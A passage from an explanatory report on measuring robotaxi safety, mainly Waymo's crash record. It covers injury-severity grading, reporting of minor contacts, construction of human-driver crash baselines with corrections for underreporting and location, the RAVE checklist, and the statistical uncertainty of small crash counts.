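| Airbag in the robotaxi | Vehicle data or inspection | No |
| Tow-away | A record of the tow | Yes |
| Repair cost | An estimate or invoice | $14,000 |
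| Delta-V | Masses and velocities, or a recorder | 12 mph for both cars |
| Injury risk, MAIS 2+ | Delta-V, direction, belt use and seat | About 14% for the passenger |
| ISO 26262 | An injury-risk estimate | S1, with an airbag |

Based on the police report alone, the crash would rank at the bottom of the injury scale, but the hospital's records show a broken bone. A company that counted only crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed would leave it out.

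If the passenger had been sitting on the left, her risk would have been about 3%, with the same delta-V and repair bill. If the robotaxi had been empty, the KABCO grade would have been O and there would have been no AIS rating, although the airbags, the tow and the delta-V would not have changed.

### Which injuries to count, and whose

A severity category should include everything worse than its label. Suppose one fleet has ten serious injuries and two deaths, and another has two serious injuries and ten deaths over the same distance. In a category for serious injuries alone, the second fleet looks 80% safer. In a category for "serious injury or worse", the two fleets are equal, and a separate count of deaths shows that the second is more dangerous. Waymo gives essentially this reason for combining the police grades A and K.

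Cumulative buckets also need fewer corrections when information arrives late. If a seriously injured person dies a week after the crash, the "serious only" count goes down, but the "serious or worse" count stays the same. The drawback is that people may add the buckets together and count the same crash several times.

Waymo grades each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. If only passengers' injuries counted, a robotaxi that protected its passengers but injured cyclists would look safe. The same choice affects airbag counts. Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark when counting crashes where an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer when counting only those where an airbag deployed in Waymo's own car. The second figure leaves out many crashes in which someone could have been hurt, because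 when another car hits the back of a robotaxi, the front airbags that deploy are in the other car.

Grading a crash by its worst injury means counting some injuries that the automated car did not cause. In one case from Waymo's release notes, a rider fell off a minibike, and the empty minibike then tumbled into a Waymo car's lane and hit it. The company first recorded no injury, since the contact hadn't hurt anyone. It later moved the case into its injury category, because police databases would count an injury anywhere in the sequence. The method also gives a crash that kills one person the same grade as a crash that kills five. The federal form includes only the highest severity, so outsiders can't correct for this.

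All these grades depend on luck. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes identical to the invented crash, each with a belted passenger by the struck door. If each passenger has a 14% risk of a moderate or worse injury, the chance that all ten avoid one is about 22%. The count of such injuries would then be zero, although the risks add up to about 1.4.

Injury grades also depend on who is in the car. A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo responds that its airbags fire even when the car is empty, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes. This is decent evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the difference in injuries, but it is weaker evidence about the most serious injuries, because airbags can fire at speeds where those are very unlikely.

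A risk grade avoids both problems if the analyst assumes a standard occupant in every car. If the calculation uses the people who were actually aboard, an empty robotaxi lowers the result just as it lowers an injury count. But risk grades are harder for outsiders to check, because they come from a model that often uses sensor data only the company holds, whereas a journalist can request a police report. Risk grades should therefore accompany injury counts rather than replace them.

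### Should companies report minor contacts?

Again excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes had a delta-V below 1 mph. The share ranges from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. Waymo says these crashes usually cause only dents and scratches.

The best argument for reporting these contacts is that they occur early and often. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious or worse injury per million miles. A new fleet that was as dangerous as human drivers would have an 81% chance of no such crash in its first million miles. It would have to drive about 14 million miles before that chance fell below 5%. During that time, minor collisions such as clipped bollards and scraped doors may be the only ones to learn from.

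Reporting minor contacts also lets outsiders check how a company has sorted its crashes, which they can't do with only a total of airbag crashes. The IIHS researchers could apply their police-report filter only because the companies had reported the slighter crashes as well. Waymo publishes a list of its federally reported crashes and marks those with injuries, airbag deployments or a delta-V below 1 mph. In its October 2024 release, Waymo changed how it identified injuries and moved several crashes into that category. It thanked two outside readers for prompting some of the changes in that release.

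The main argument against counting minor contacts is that there is little human data to compare them with. People seldom report a scratched bumper, and many never notice one. Waymo calls the human benchmark for any property damage or injury the "least trustworthy" one available. Its safety page gives two figures for the share of human property-damage crashes that go unreported to police, 60% and 69.7%, and cites the same NHTSA study for both. One may be a mistake, but using the higher figure instead of the lower would raise the estimated number of human crashes by about a third. Both figures are for crashes with damage, so they exclude contacts that leave no mark.

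Waymo stopped publishing this comparison after the rules changed in June 2025, because no human-driver dataset uses the same asymmetric threshold for minor damage.

In May 2026, after reviewing thousands of reports, NHTSA concluded that "fender bender" incidents were "less likely to provide actionable information" than the crashes it still collects. It also declined to require reports of near-misses because of the extra work for companies. The agency has reason not to spend its time on low-value reports, but that doesn't justify a company keeping minor contacts private, since it has already recorded them and can publish a list with little effort.

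On balance, companies should publish minor contacts but not use them to claim that a system is some percentage better or worse than human drivers. They are useful because they show readers what kinds of mistakes a system makes and which crashes the company left out of its main figures.

### Do minor crashes predict severe ones?

If minor crashes reliably predicted severe ones, nobody would need to wait 14 million miles. The hope has a long history in industrial safety, where managers have often assumed that a fixed number of small accidents stands behind every fatal one. For road crashes the assumption fails as soon as the mix of crash types changes. Schwall and colleagues give the following shares for human-driven crashes on urban US roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, from 2016 to 2018:

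| Type of crash | Share of police-reported crashes | Share of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 34% | 5% |
| Angled, mostly at intersections | 27% | 24% |
| Leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over | 20% | 27% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 11% | 1% |
| Head-on, or sideswipe in opposite directions | 5% | 9% |
| Striking a pedestrian or cyclist | 2% | 33% |

A crash in which a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist is roughly a hundred times as likely to be fatal as a rear-end crash. If a system halved rear-end crashes and changed nothing else, total crashes would fall by 17% and fatal ones by 2.5%. If it instead prevented every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist, total crashes would fall by 2% and fatal ones by a third.

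Waymo's record shows the same problem. Its human benchmark has about 18 crashes with any injury for each one with a serious or worse injury. Waymo's published rates and reductions imply about 183 injury crashes through June 2026, so the human ratio would predict about ten serious ones. The actual number was about three. A likely reason is that front-to-rear collisions, which are seldom severe, made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's. Three crashes are too few to establish a new ratio, and Waymo may still be waiting for some police reports. But the human ratio would have been a poor guide to Waymo's serious crashes, and it would underestimate them for a system that handled traffic queues well and pedestrians badly, which is a more dangerous error.

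Naturalistic driving studies provide the best evidence on human drivers' small crashes. Researchers put cameras and motion sensors in volunteers' cars and record everything, including contacts that nobody would report. The largest American study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded more than 3,000 drivers between 2010 and 2013. Its analysts sorted crashes into four levels: those with an injury, airbag deployment, rollover or tow; those serious enough for a police report; minor contacts; and low-risk tyre strikes, such as brushing a kerb. Virginia Tech researchers who analysed the data for Google in 2016 estimated about 14 minor contacts per million miles. A later study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, in which the robotaxi company Cruise took part, found a total crash rate several times as high. Dense streets explain some of the difference and differing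 definitions probably explain more, so neither rate is a suitable benchmark for another city.

The same kind of study supports a limited use of surrogates, events that stand in for crashes too rare to count. Virginia Tech's earlier 100-Car study recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, and the two tended to rise and fall together. Most of those crashes were minor, though, so the result links near-crashes to minor crashes and provides little evidence about deaths. Even SHRP 2 recorded far too few fatal crashes to test whether near-crashes rise and fall with them.

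A better surrogate would account for how bad the collision could have been. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* includes one candidate, an extended delta-V that accounts for the road users' masses and the angle between them. It gives more weight to a near-miss with a truck at an intersection than to one in a parking lot. Minor crashes are also more informative about severe crashes of the same type. A rise in gentle rear-end contacts is a reason to expect a rise in violent rear-end crashes, but it is little evidence about crashes with pedestrians.

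### A ladder that both kinds of data can fill

The grades below are listed from most to least severe. Each grade includes all crashes in the grades above it, and the worst outcome for anyone in a crash determines its grade.

| Rung | Source for automated cars | Source for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Federal reports, checked against police records | Good: a national count of fatal crashes |
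| Serious injury or worse (KABCO A or K) | Police reports that the company requests | Good: police data, though with no correction for unreported crashes |
| Any reported injury or worse | Federal reports and their narratives | Usable: police data, adjusted because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported |
| Police-reported crash or worse | Company records and police reports | Uneven: police in California under-record crashes with only property damage |
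| Any property damage or worse | Company records, since the federal files are no longer complete | **Mostly missing:** rough estimates from surveys and insurance |
| Any contact | Company records | **Missing:** only samples from naturalistic studies |

Airbag deployment in any vehicle should not be a severity grade, because airbags can deploy when no one is hurt and people can be hurt when none deploy. It is still worth publishing as a separate measure, since police record it for human drivers and it doesn't depend on whether the robotaxi was carrying anyone. There is no estimate of how many airbag crashes by human drivers go unreported.

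For the two lowest severity grades, a company can publish its own counts with the delta-V of each contact and leave the human-driver column blank. Waymo does this with its 41% figure and says that nobody can yet estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty. Filling the column would take a new naturalistic study in the cities where robotaxis operate, using the same definition of a contact for robotaxis and human drivers.

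## Building the human-driver baseline

Researchers have to estimate how often human drivers crash on a particular set of streets, because nobody records it directly. They combine police crash reports with government estimates of how far people drive. The resulting crash rate is the human baseline, and how they calculate it can determine whether a robotaxi fleet looks more dangerous than human drivers or much safer.

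Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) set out the method behind Waymo's published comparisons in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They all work for Waymo and so have an interest in the result, but they used only public data and list the database fields they relied on, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

### From police reports to a crash rate

The calculation starts with an outcome, such as a crash in which anyone was injured. It has to be an outcome that police reports and robotaxi reports record in about the same way. Scanlon and colleagues prefer to count crashes with an airbag deployment, a serious injury or a death, because police miss fewer of them.

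The researchers then kept only vehicles and roads like the fleet's. They left out heavy trucks, motorcycles and parked cars, and they excluded freeways because robotaxis carried passengers only on ordinary streets at the time of the study. If a San Francisco report didn't give a vehicle's type, they counted the vehicle as 0.89 of a passenger vehicle, because 89% of vehicles of known type were passenger vehicles.

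Each restriction has to apply to both the crashes and the mileage. According to Scanlon and colleagues, a 2017 study of Google's test cars by the IIHS researchers Teoh and Kidd left freeway miles out of the human mileage but counted freeway crashes. By itself, that mismatch makes the human crash rate look higher than it is.

The baseline also has to come from the places where the fleet drives. Human drivers in San Francisco have about 5.8 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets, compared with 1.8 nationally. Using local data loses little statistical precision, because even one city's drivers cover far more miles than a robotaxi fleet. The loss is larger for fatal crashes, because they are rare. Only 34 passenger vehicles were in fatal crashes on San Francisco's surface streets in 2022.

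Finally, the researchers count the vehicles in the remaining crashes and divide by the miles driven. State agencies estimate those miles by measuring average daily traffic on a sample of road segments and multiplying it by the length of the road.

The table shows how these steps change San Francisco's 2022 figures. The injury restriction comes late so that the effect of the other steps is visible. The last two rows are corrections explained below.

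| Step | Count | Miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 5,809 | 2,239 million | 2.6 |
| Vehicles in those crashes | 9,482 | 2,239 million | 4.2 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 8,492 | 1,932 million | 4.4 |
| Surface streets only | 5,049 | 862 million | 5.9 |
| Injury crashes only | 3,426 | 862 million | 4.0 |
| Corrected for unreported crashes | 5,015 | 862 million | 5.8 |
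| Weighted by where Waymo drives | × 1.38 | | 8.0 |

Suppose a fleet has 3 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco. That rate is 16% above the figure in the first row but 63% below the figure in the last row. Someone might calculate the first-row figure from the city's crash total and mileage.

Waymo also excludes some of its own crashes to match the police data. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked, because police treat parked cars as fixed objects, and crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if its driving may have contributed. The second exclusion is fair, since police databases don't count untouched human-driven cars either. But a company should list these no-contact crashes separately, because they may reveal a defect.

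### Crashes and crashed vehicles

The second row corrects a common mistake in the first, which is counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate is comparable only with a human-driver rate that counts each vehicle in a crash separately. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, and divides by its own cars' mileage. When a robotaxi and a private car collide, the company counts one crash and leaves out the private car's miles. For human drivers, the mileage includes every car, so a collision between two of them has to count twice.

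Scanlon and colleagues illustrate this with an invented town of six cars that each drive 2,000 miles in a year. Two of them collide, and a third runs off the road. The town has had two crashes in 12,000 miles, or one per 6,000. But three drivers have crashed, so a driver crashes once every 4,000 miles on average. A company that owned the six cars and tracked them with sensors would also count three crashed cars.

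A human baseline that counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles makes human drivers look too safe. Crashes nationally involve an average of 1.78 vehicles, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would appear 78% more dangerous. It would have to crash about 44% less often than people to look equally safe. Scanlon and colleagues found this error in at least five earlier studies. One earlier reviewer had argued that the vehicle-level rate was the improper one, but gave no mathematical reason.

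Deaths per mile cause a similar problem. In 2021, US roads had 1.37 deaths but 1.96 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used deaths per mile as if it were a crashed-vehicle rate in their influential 2016 study of how many miles a company would need to drive to demonstrate safety.

Another drawback of counting injured people per mile is that the rate can fall as a fleet grows, even if each car crashes as often as before. As the fleet grows, a larger share of its crashes will involve two of its own cars. Such a crash may injure no more people than any other, but the fleet's mileage includes both cars.

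### Correcting for crashes that police never record

Police records miss some human-driver crashes, while a robotaxi's sensors detect nearly all of its own, so a fair comparison has to adjust the human crash rate for underreporting. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain the other 68%, and dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 (multiplying it by about 1.47) gives the full rate. Multiplying by 1.32 would correct too little, turning 68 recorded crashes into about 90 instead of 100.

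The 32% comes from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a study for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023). Scanlon and colleagues list its exact figures as 31.9% for injury crashes and 59.7% for crashes with only property damage. Waymo's safety page gives two figures for property-damage crashes: 60%, which is the rounded value, and 69.7%, which is almost certainly a misprint for 59.7%. Scanlon and colleagues multiply recorded property-damage crashes by 2.48, which matches 59.7%, while 69.7% would require a factor of 3.30. The misprint doesn't affect Waymo's injury comparisons, which use the injury-crash percentage.

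The correction matters most when a fleet's crash rate is close to the human rate. Police recorded about 4.0 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, or 5.8 after correction. A fleet with a rate of 1.0 would be 75% below the human rate without the correction and 83% below with it. A fleet with a rate of 3.6 would go from 10% below to 38% below. Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to publish both versions, which is sensible because the correction is a national estimate that may not fit a particular city.

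The underlying evidence is also old and mixed. NHTSA collected data on 2,299 crashes in a telephone survey completed in 2010 and estimated that about 30% of all crashes went unreported, compared with 47% in a 1981 survey. Most of the crashes in the 2010 survey caused only property damage, so the 60% estimate is about twice what the respondents' answers suggest. Blincoe and colleagues combined the survey with insurance records and other sources, which must account for much of the difference.

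Police miss some serious injuries too. San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records and found that, among severely injured people, 39% of vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists had no police report. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that only 6% of people with serious injuries (MAIS 3) have no police report nationally, but San Francisco defined severity differently, counting any visit to a trauma centre as severe. Waymo does not correct its serious-injury baseline for underreporting, so its comparison probably understates its advantage over human drivers.

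For property damage, the correction for unreported crashes is too uncertain to support a precise comparison. Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech, who analysed the SHRP 2 driving study for Google in 2016, estimated that 84% of the property-damage crashes that qualify for a police report never get one. Using their estimate, the human-driver rate in San Francisco for crashes with any damage or injury is 17.6 per million miles, compared with 10.5 using the estimate by Blincoe and colleagues. A fleet with a rate of 14 would crash a third more often than human drivers under the lower baseline, but a fifth less often under the higher one.

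California's records are also incomplete because police departments don't have to send the state their reports on crashes without injuries. Such crashes make up 72% of police-reported crashes in the Phoenix area, 52% in Los Angeles and 33% in San Francisco. If San Francisco had the same mix as Phoenix, its police-reported rate would be about 14 per million miles instead of 5.9. Some of the difference may be real, and Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for requiring reports ($300, compared with $1,000 in California). But missing records may help explain why IIHS found a smaller advantage for Waymo in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

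Researchers can also remove minor robotaxi crashes that police would not normally record, as IIHS did, instead of scaling up the human crashes. They then don't have to guess how many human crashes are missing, but someone has to judge each robotaxi crash from a short description. Because those judgments are uncertain, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses two definitions of a police-reportable crash to set upper and lower bounds on the result. It also compares the mix of crash types, such as the share of rear-end collisions. This works even for operators that don't publish their mileage, but it can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers.

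### Adjusting for where in the city the fleet drives

Even within a city, some streets are more dangerous than others, and robotaxis go where their passengers want to go. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, calculate what the human crash rate would be if people distributed their driving across the city as Waymo does. The formula is a weighted average:

**adjusted baseline = sum over all districts of (fleet's share of miles in the district × human crash rate in the district)**

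Suppose a city has two districts:

| District | Human miles | Crashed vehicles | Human rate per million miles | Fleet's share of its own miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 200 million | 1,600 | 8 | 70% |
| Suburbs | 800 million | 2,400 | 3 | 30% |
| Whole city | 1,000 million | 4,000 | 4 | 100% |

The ordinary baseline is 4 crashed vehicles per million miles. The adjusted baseline is (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 3), or 6.5. A fleet with a rate of 5 would be 25% above the ordinary baseline but 23% below the adjusted one. If the fleet instead did 90% of its driving in the suburbs, the adjusted baseline would be 3.5, and the same rate would be 43% above it.

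Chen and colleagues adjusted the human baseline using map cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and 21.9 million of Waymo's driverless miles. The adjustment raised the baseline for police-reported crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in the Phoenix area. For serious injuries, it raised the baseline by 47% in San Francisco and left it about the same in Los Angeles.

The adjustment doesn't always favour the company. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the adjusted baseline was then lower than the city's average. It rose as the service spread to the busier north-east, so the baseline has to change with the fleet's service area. Waymo's current San Francisco baseline for injury crashes is 6.7 per million miles, below the 8.0 in the table of steps, perhaps partly because the service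 now covers more of the Bay Area.

The method's mileage data lack traffic counts for many small local roads, so they may understate the miles driven in a cell with many such roads and overstate its crash rate. Police also record some crash locations imprecisely. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues used fairly large cells, but a large cell can contain both a quiet street and a dangerous junction. They expect large cells to make the adjustment smaller than it should be.

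The differences between cities are larger still. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated fatal-crash baselines for the 50 most populous US urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. A national average would be about three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's.

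A company should also adjust its baseline for road type when its fleet expands. Across the 50 areas, the fatal-crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A company that added freeway miles but kept its surface-street baseline would seem safer even if its driving had not improved. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues built freeway baselines to avoid this problem.

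### Time of day, weather and other gaps

Time of day is harder to adjust for, because the usual mileage data give only an annual average for each road. Chen and colleagues found hourly mileage for San Francisco, but only from 2016. Waymo did 40.5% of its driving between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for people. The police-reported crash rate in those hours was 25% above the average. Adjusting for time alone raised the baseline by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. Chen and colleagues warn that time and place may interact, so multiplying the two adjustments could be wrong.

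In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later found a new source of hourly mileage data. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people do only 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 am, but their crash rate then is two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times on weekends. The share of Waymo's driving done overnight is about four times as large. If that means 6% of its miles fall in those hours, and the human crash rate then is four times the average, the human baseline should be about 14% higher. Waymo's main safety page does not yet make this adjustment, so it probably understates Waymo's advantage over the average driver in this respect.

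Matching the baseline by hour gives more weight to drivers who are drunk or tired, who are part of the reason crash rates rise at night. This is partly fair, because any car on the road at 2 am is more likely to be hit by a drunk driver. But it also compares the robotaxi with more drunk drivers, which is of little use to a passenger whose alternative is a sober taxi driver.

The human baseline does not control for weather because there are no data on how many miles people drive in heavy rain or fog. Waymo's cars stop operating in the worst conditions, while the human baseline includes driving in them. This favours Waymo, though probably not by much, since such weather is rare in the cities Chen and colleagues studied. Those cities also get little snow, so their baselines provide no evidence about winter driving in a place like Chicago.

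The baseline can also be out of date, because police data appear months or years after the crashes, while federal robotaxi data appear monthly. Between 2021 and 2022, the recorded injury-crash rate rose by 5% in San Francisco and fell by 7% in Los Angeles. For a fleet driving in 2026, a 2022 baseline could therefore be wrong by more than these one-year changes.

### The choice of comparison driver

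So far the baseline has been an average over all miles driven, so people who drive more count for more. It includes miles driven by teenagers, drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. Other comparisons are reasonable, but most lack good data.

| Comparison driver | What the comparison can show | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver in the area | Whether the fleet has fewer crashes than existing traffic | Police reports and public mileage |
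| Sober, attentive driver | Whether the fleet drives as well as a person who is driving properly | Some crash data, almost no mileage |
| Human ride-hail driver | Whether a passenger is safer than in an ordinary ride-hail car | A 2023 study in San Francisco and reports to a California regulator |
| Driver of a recent car | Whether the advantage goes beyond having a modern vehicle | Insurance claims held by Swiss Re |

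Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver to measure their effect on the status quo. Safety researchers have long evaluated new technology such as automatic emergency braking this way. The average driver is a good baseline for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce crashes, assuming they replace typical driving. But the average includes drunk drivers, so beating it is a fairly low standard for a system that alcohol can't impair.

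A baseline for sober, attentive drivers requires knowing how many miles people drive in that state, and nobody records this. Researchers can simulate such a driver with a model, as Waymo does, but that doesn't give an observed crash rate. Cost estimates from Blincoe and colleagues give a rough idea of how far these drivers differ from the average. Crashes cost the US economy $340 billion in 2019, of which alcohol caused about $57 billion and distracted-driving crashes accounted for $98 billion. Even if the two categories never overlapped and sober, attentive driving would have prevented all of these crashes, the cost would fall by only 46%. This is only a guide, since it measures costs rather than crashes, but it suggests that a fleet with 80% fewer crashes than the average driver would probably also crash less often than sober, attentive drivers, while a fleet with 20% fewer might not.

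Ride-hail drivers are a natural comparison for robotaxis because they do the same work, including driving at night and stopping at busy kerbs. In 2023 Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan, working with General Motors and Virginia Tech, published a study of 5.6 million miles of mostly ride-hail driving in San Francisco. They identified crashes from vehicle sensors, video and insurance records. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, supported the research and used the result as the main baseline for its driverless cars.

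A study of ride-hail drivers found 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one about every 15,400 miles. At that rate, a full-time driver covering 30,000 miles a year would crash about twice a year, so most of these crashes must have been very minor. The rate is roughly four to six times what Scanlon and colleagues estimated for crashes causing any damage or injury in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the study doesn't make clear how severe an event had to be to count as a crash. Without a clear threshold, we can't tell whether ride-hail drivers crash more often than other people or the researchers just recorded smaller contacts.

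Chen and Shladover (2024) instead used the crash reports that ride-hail companies such as Uber file with California's utilities regulator. They compared Uber drivers in San Francisco with supervised test cars and with the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. Their comparison also had no minimum crash severity, and they acknowledged that human drivers probably reported fewer of their crashes. Waymo says it doesn't use a ride-hail baseline because no public data cover such drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

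Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, in which someone else in a crash asks for compensation. Insurers hear about many crashes that police don't. These claims also leave out most crashes in which the other driver was clearly responsible, so they reflect fault more closely than police counts do.

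In the first study, Swiss Re compared Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles with a human baseline of more than 600,000 claims from an estimated 125 billion miles of driving. It found a statistically significant reduction in both property-damage and injury claims. It adjusted for location by giving more weight to customers living in the postcodes where Waymo drove most. This adjustment is approximate, since people often crash away from home. The baseline also included freeway driving, which should lower the human claim rate and make Waymo's advantage look smaller.

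In the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Having a modern vehicle therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's lower claim rates.

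Outsiders can't inspect the Swiss Re data behind the claims studies, a weakness the police-based baselines don't have. Someone also has to decide to file a claim, and people may be more willing to do that when the other party is a large company. But insurance claims and police reports have different gaps, so it is encouraging for Waymo that both suggest a large advantage over human drivers.

### The RAVE checklist

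In January 2024 researchers from universities, insurers and industry met in Washington to discuss how to compare automated fleets with human drivers. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, published the resulting recommendations. The name stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the authors include employees of Waymo, Cruise, IIHS and Swiss Re. They make fifteen recommendations in three groups:

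- **Quality and validity:** match the two groups' crashes, driving conditions and units; when unsure, choose the assumption less favourable to the fleet; prefer outcomes that people can observe directly; justify any corrections; and state the uncertainty.
- **Transparency:** name the data sources; show how the two groups differ; describe the fleet, including whether a human was supervising; give enough detail for others to repeat the work; and list the limitations.
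- **Interpretation:** take account of earlier research; ask a specific question; draw only conclusions that the study supports; be careful about applying results for minor crashes to severe ones; and give rates as crashes per mile.

The paper considers "Is this system safer than human drivers?" too vague to be a research question. A better question specifies the outcome, the comparison drivers and the area, such as "Does the system have fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same city?" The paper also says researchers should not use crashes from supervised testing to draw conclusions about driverless performance.

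The recommendations comprise 43 items, of which 28 are required and 15 are only recommended. Studies are required to use matching units, which would rule out comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with human crashes. But accounting for differences in where and when the two groups drive is only recommended, even though location alone changed San Francisco's baseline by 38%. This may be to avoid disqualifying studies for which no detailed mileage data exist. Still, a study could meet every requirement and reach the wrong conclusion because its fleet drove on easier streets. Readers should treat accounting for these differences as essential whenever the fleet serves only part of a city.

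Crashes per mile is preferable to miles per crash, even though each is the inverse of the other, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean different reductions in crashes. For example, one system might drive 1 million miles per crash against a human baseline of 750,000, and another 500,000 against a baseline of 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than human drivers do. But over 3 million miles, the first system would have three crashes instead of four, a 25% reduction, and the second would have six instead of twelve, a 50% reduction.

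Crashes per mile are also easier to add than miles per crash. If a fleet has 5 crashes of one type and 10 of another per million miles, it has 15 in total. In miles per crash, the same rates are 200,000 and 100,000, and few readers would work out in their heads that they combine to about 67,000.

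## What driverless crash rates show so far, and with what certainty

Only Waymo has a driverless record long and public enough for a detailed comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about three crashes with a serious or worse injury, while Waymo's figures imply that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas.

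The table shows crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate comes first, then the human baseline, then the difference.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious injury or worse | Any injury | Airbag in any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 (−95%) | 0.67 / 3.77 (−82%) | 0.29 / 1.61 (−82%) |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 (−90%) | 0.56 / 1.95 (−71%) | 0.30 / 1.32 (−77%) |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 (−94%) | 0.67 / 6.71 (−90%) | 0.32 / 1.93 (−84%) |
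| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 (−100%) | 0.86 / 2.49 (−65%) | 0.28 / 1.23 (−77%) |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 (−100%) | 0.52 / 3.25 (−84%) | 0.24 / 2.32 (−90%) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 (−100%) | 0.81 / 6.44 (−87%) | 0.23 / 2.77 (−92%) |

Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five areas, while the human baseline ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The difference between Waymo's 65% reduction in Los Angeles and its 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes mostly from the baselines. If San Francisco's baseline were too high, the calculated reduction there would be too high as well.

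The overall result has been stable. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and the figure is now 82%.

### How much three crashes can show

With the same cars on the same roads, Waymo could easily have had one serious crash or six instead of three. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which suits events that are rare and independent of each other. If a fleet would have μ crashes on average over some distance, then:

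**probability of exactly k crashes = μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!**

The exact 95% interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with three observed crashes, runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer crashes if the true average were 8.8, and the same chance of seeing three or more if it were 0.6. The interval is between 1% and 15% of the 58 crashes expected from human drivers, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The human baseline adds little uncertainty of this kind because it covers billions of miles.

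Two crashes since June could change the count. On 26 July, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, according to The Machine Record's summary of Waymo's federal report, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The Waymo never touched the pedestrian, but Waymo grades a crash by the worst injury in the sequence, so this one may count. On 16 November, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). If both cars were driverless, that crash could count twice, because the rate counts crashed vehicles.

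Suppose these are the only additions and they bring the total to six. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so by the end of November the number expected from human drivers would have risen to about 76. The reduction would be 92%, with an interval from 83% to 97%, so doubling the count would make little difference to the conclusion. The interval should be a bit wider, since two cars in the same crash are not independent events.

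### Cities with no serious crashes

Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the certainty of that result differs greatly among the three cities. When a fleet has had no crashes of some kind, the rule of three puts the true average over that distance below 3, with 95% confidence, because a fleet that averages 3 crashes has a chance of e^(−3), or about 5%, of having none.

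Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 over the same distance. Waymo's true average is probably below 3, a reduction of at least 70%. In Austin, the expected number for human drivers is about 3.6, so the reduction could be as small as 16%. In Atlanta it is only 1.9, so Waymo's serious-crash rate could be up to 58% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own intervals allow for error in both directions, which raises the limit from 3 to about 3.7. By that stricter test, neither Austin's nor Atlanta's result is statistically significant.

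### The correction for unreported crashes

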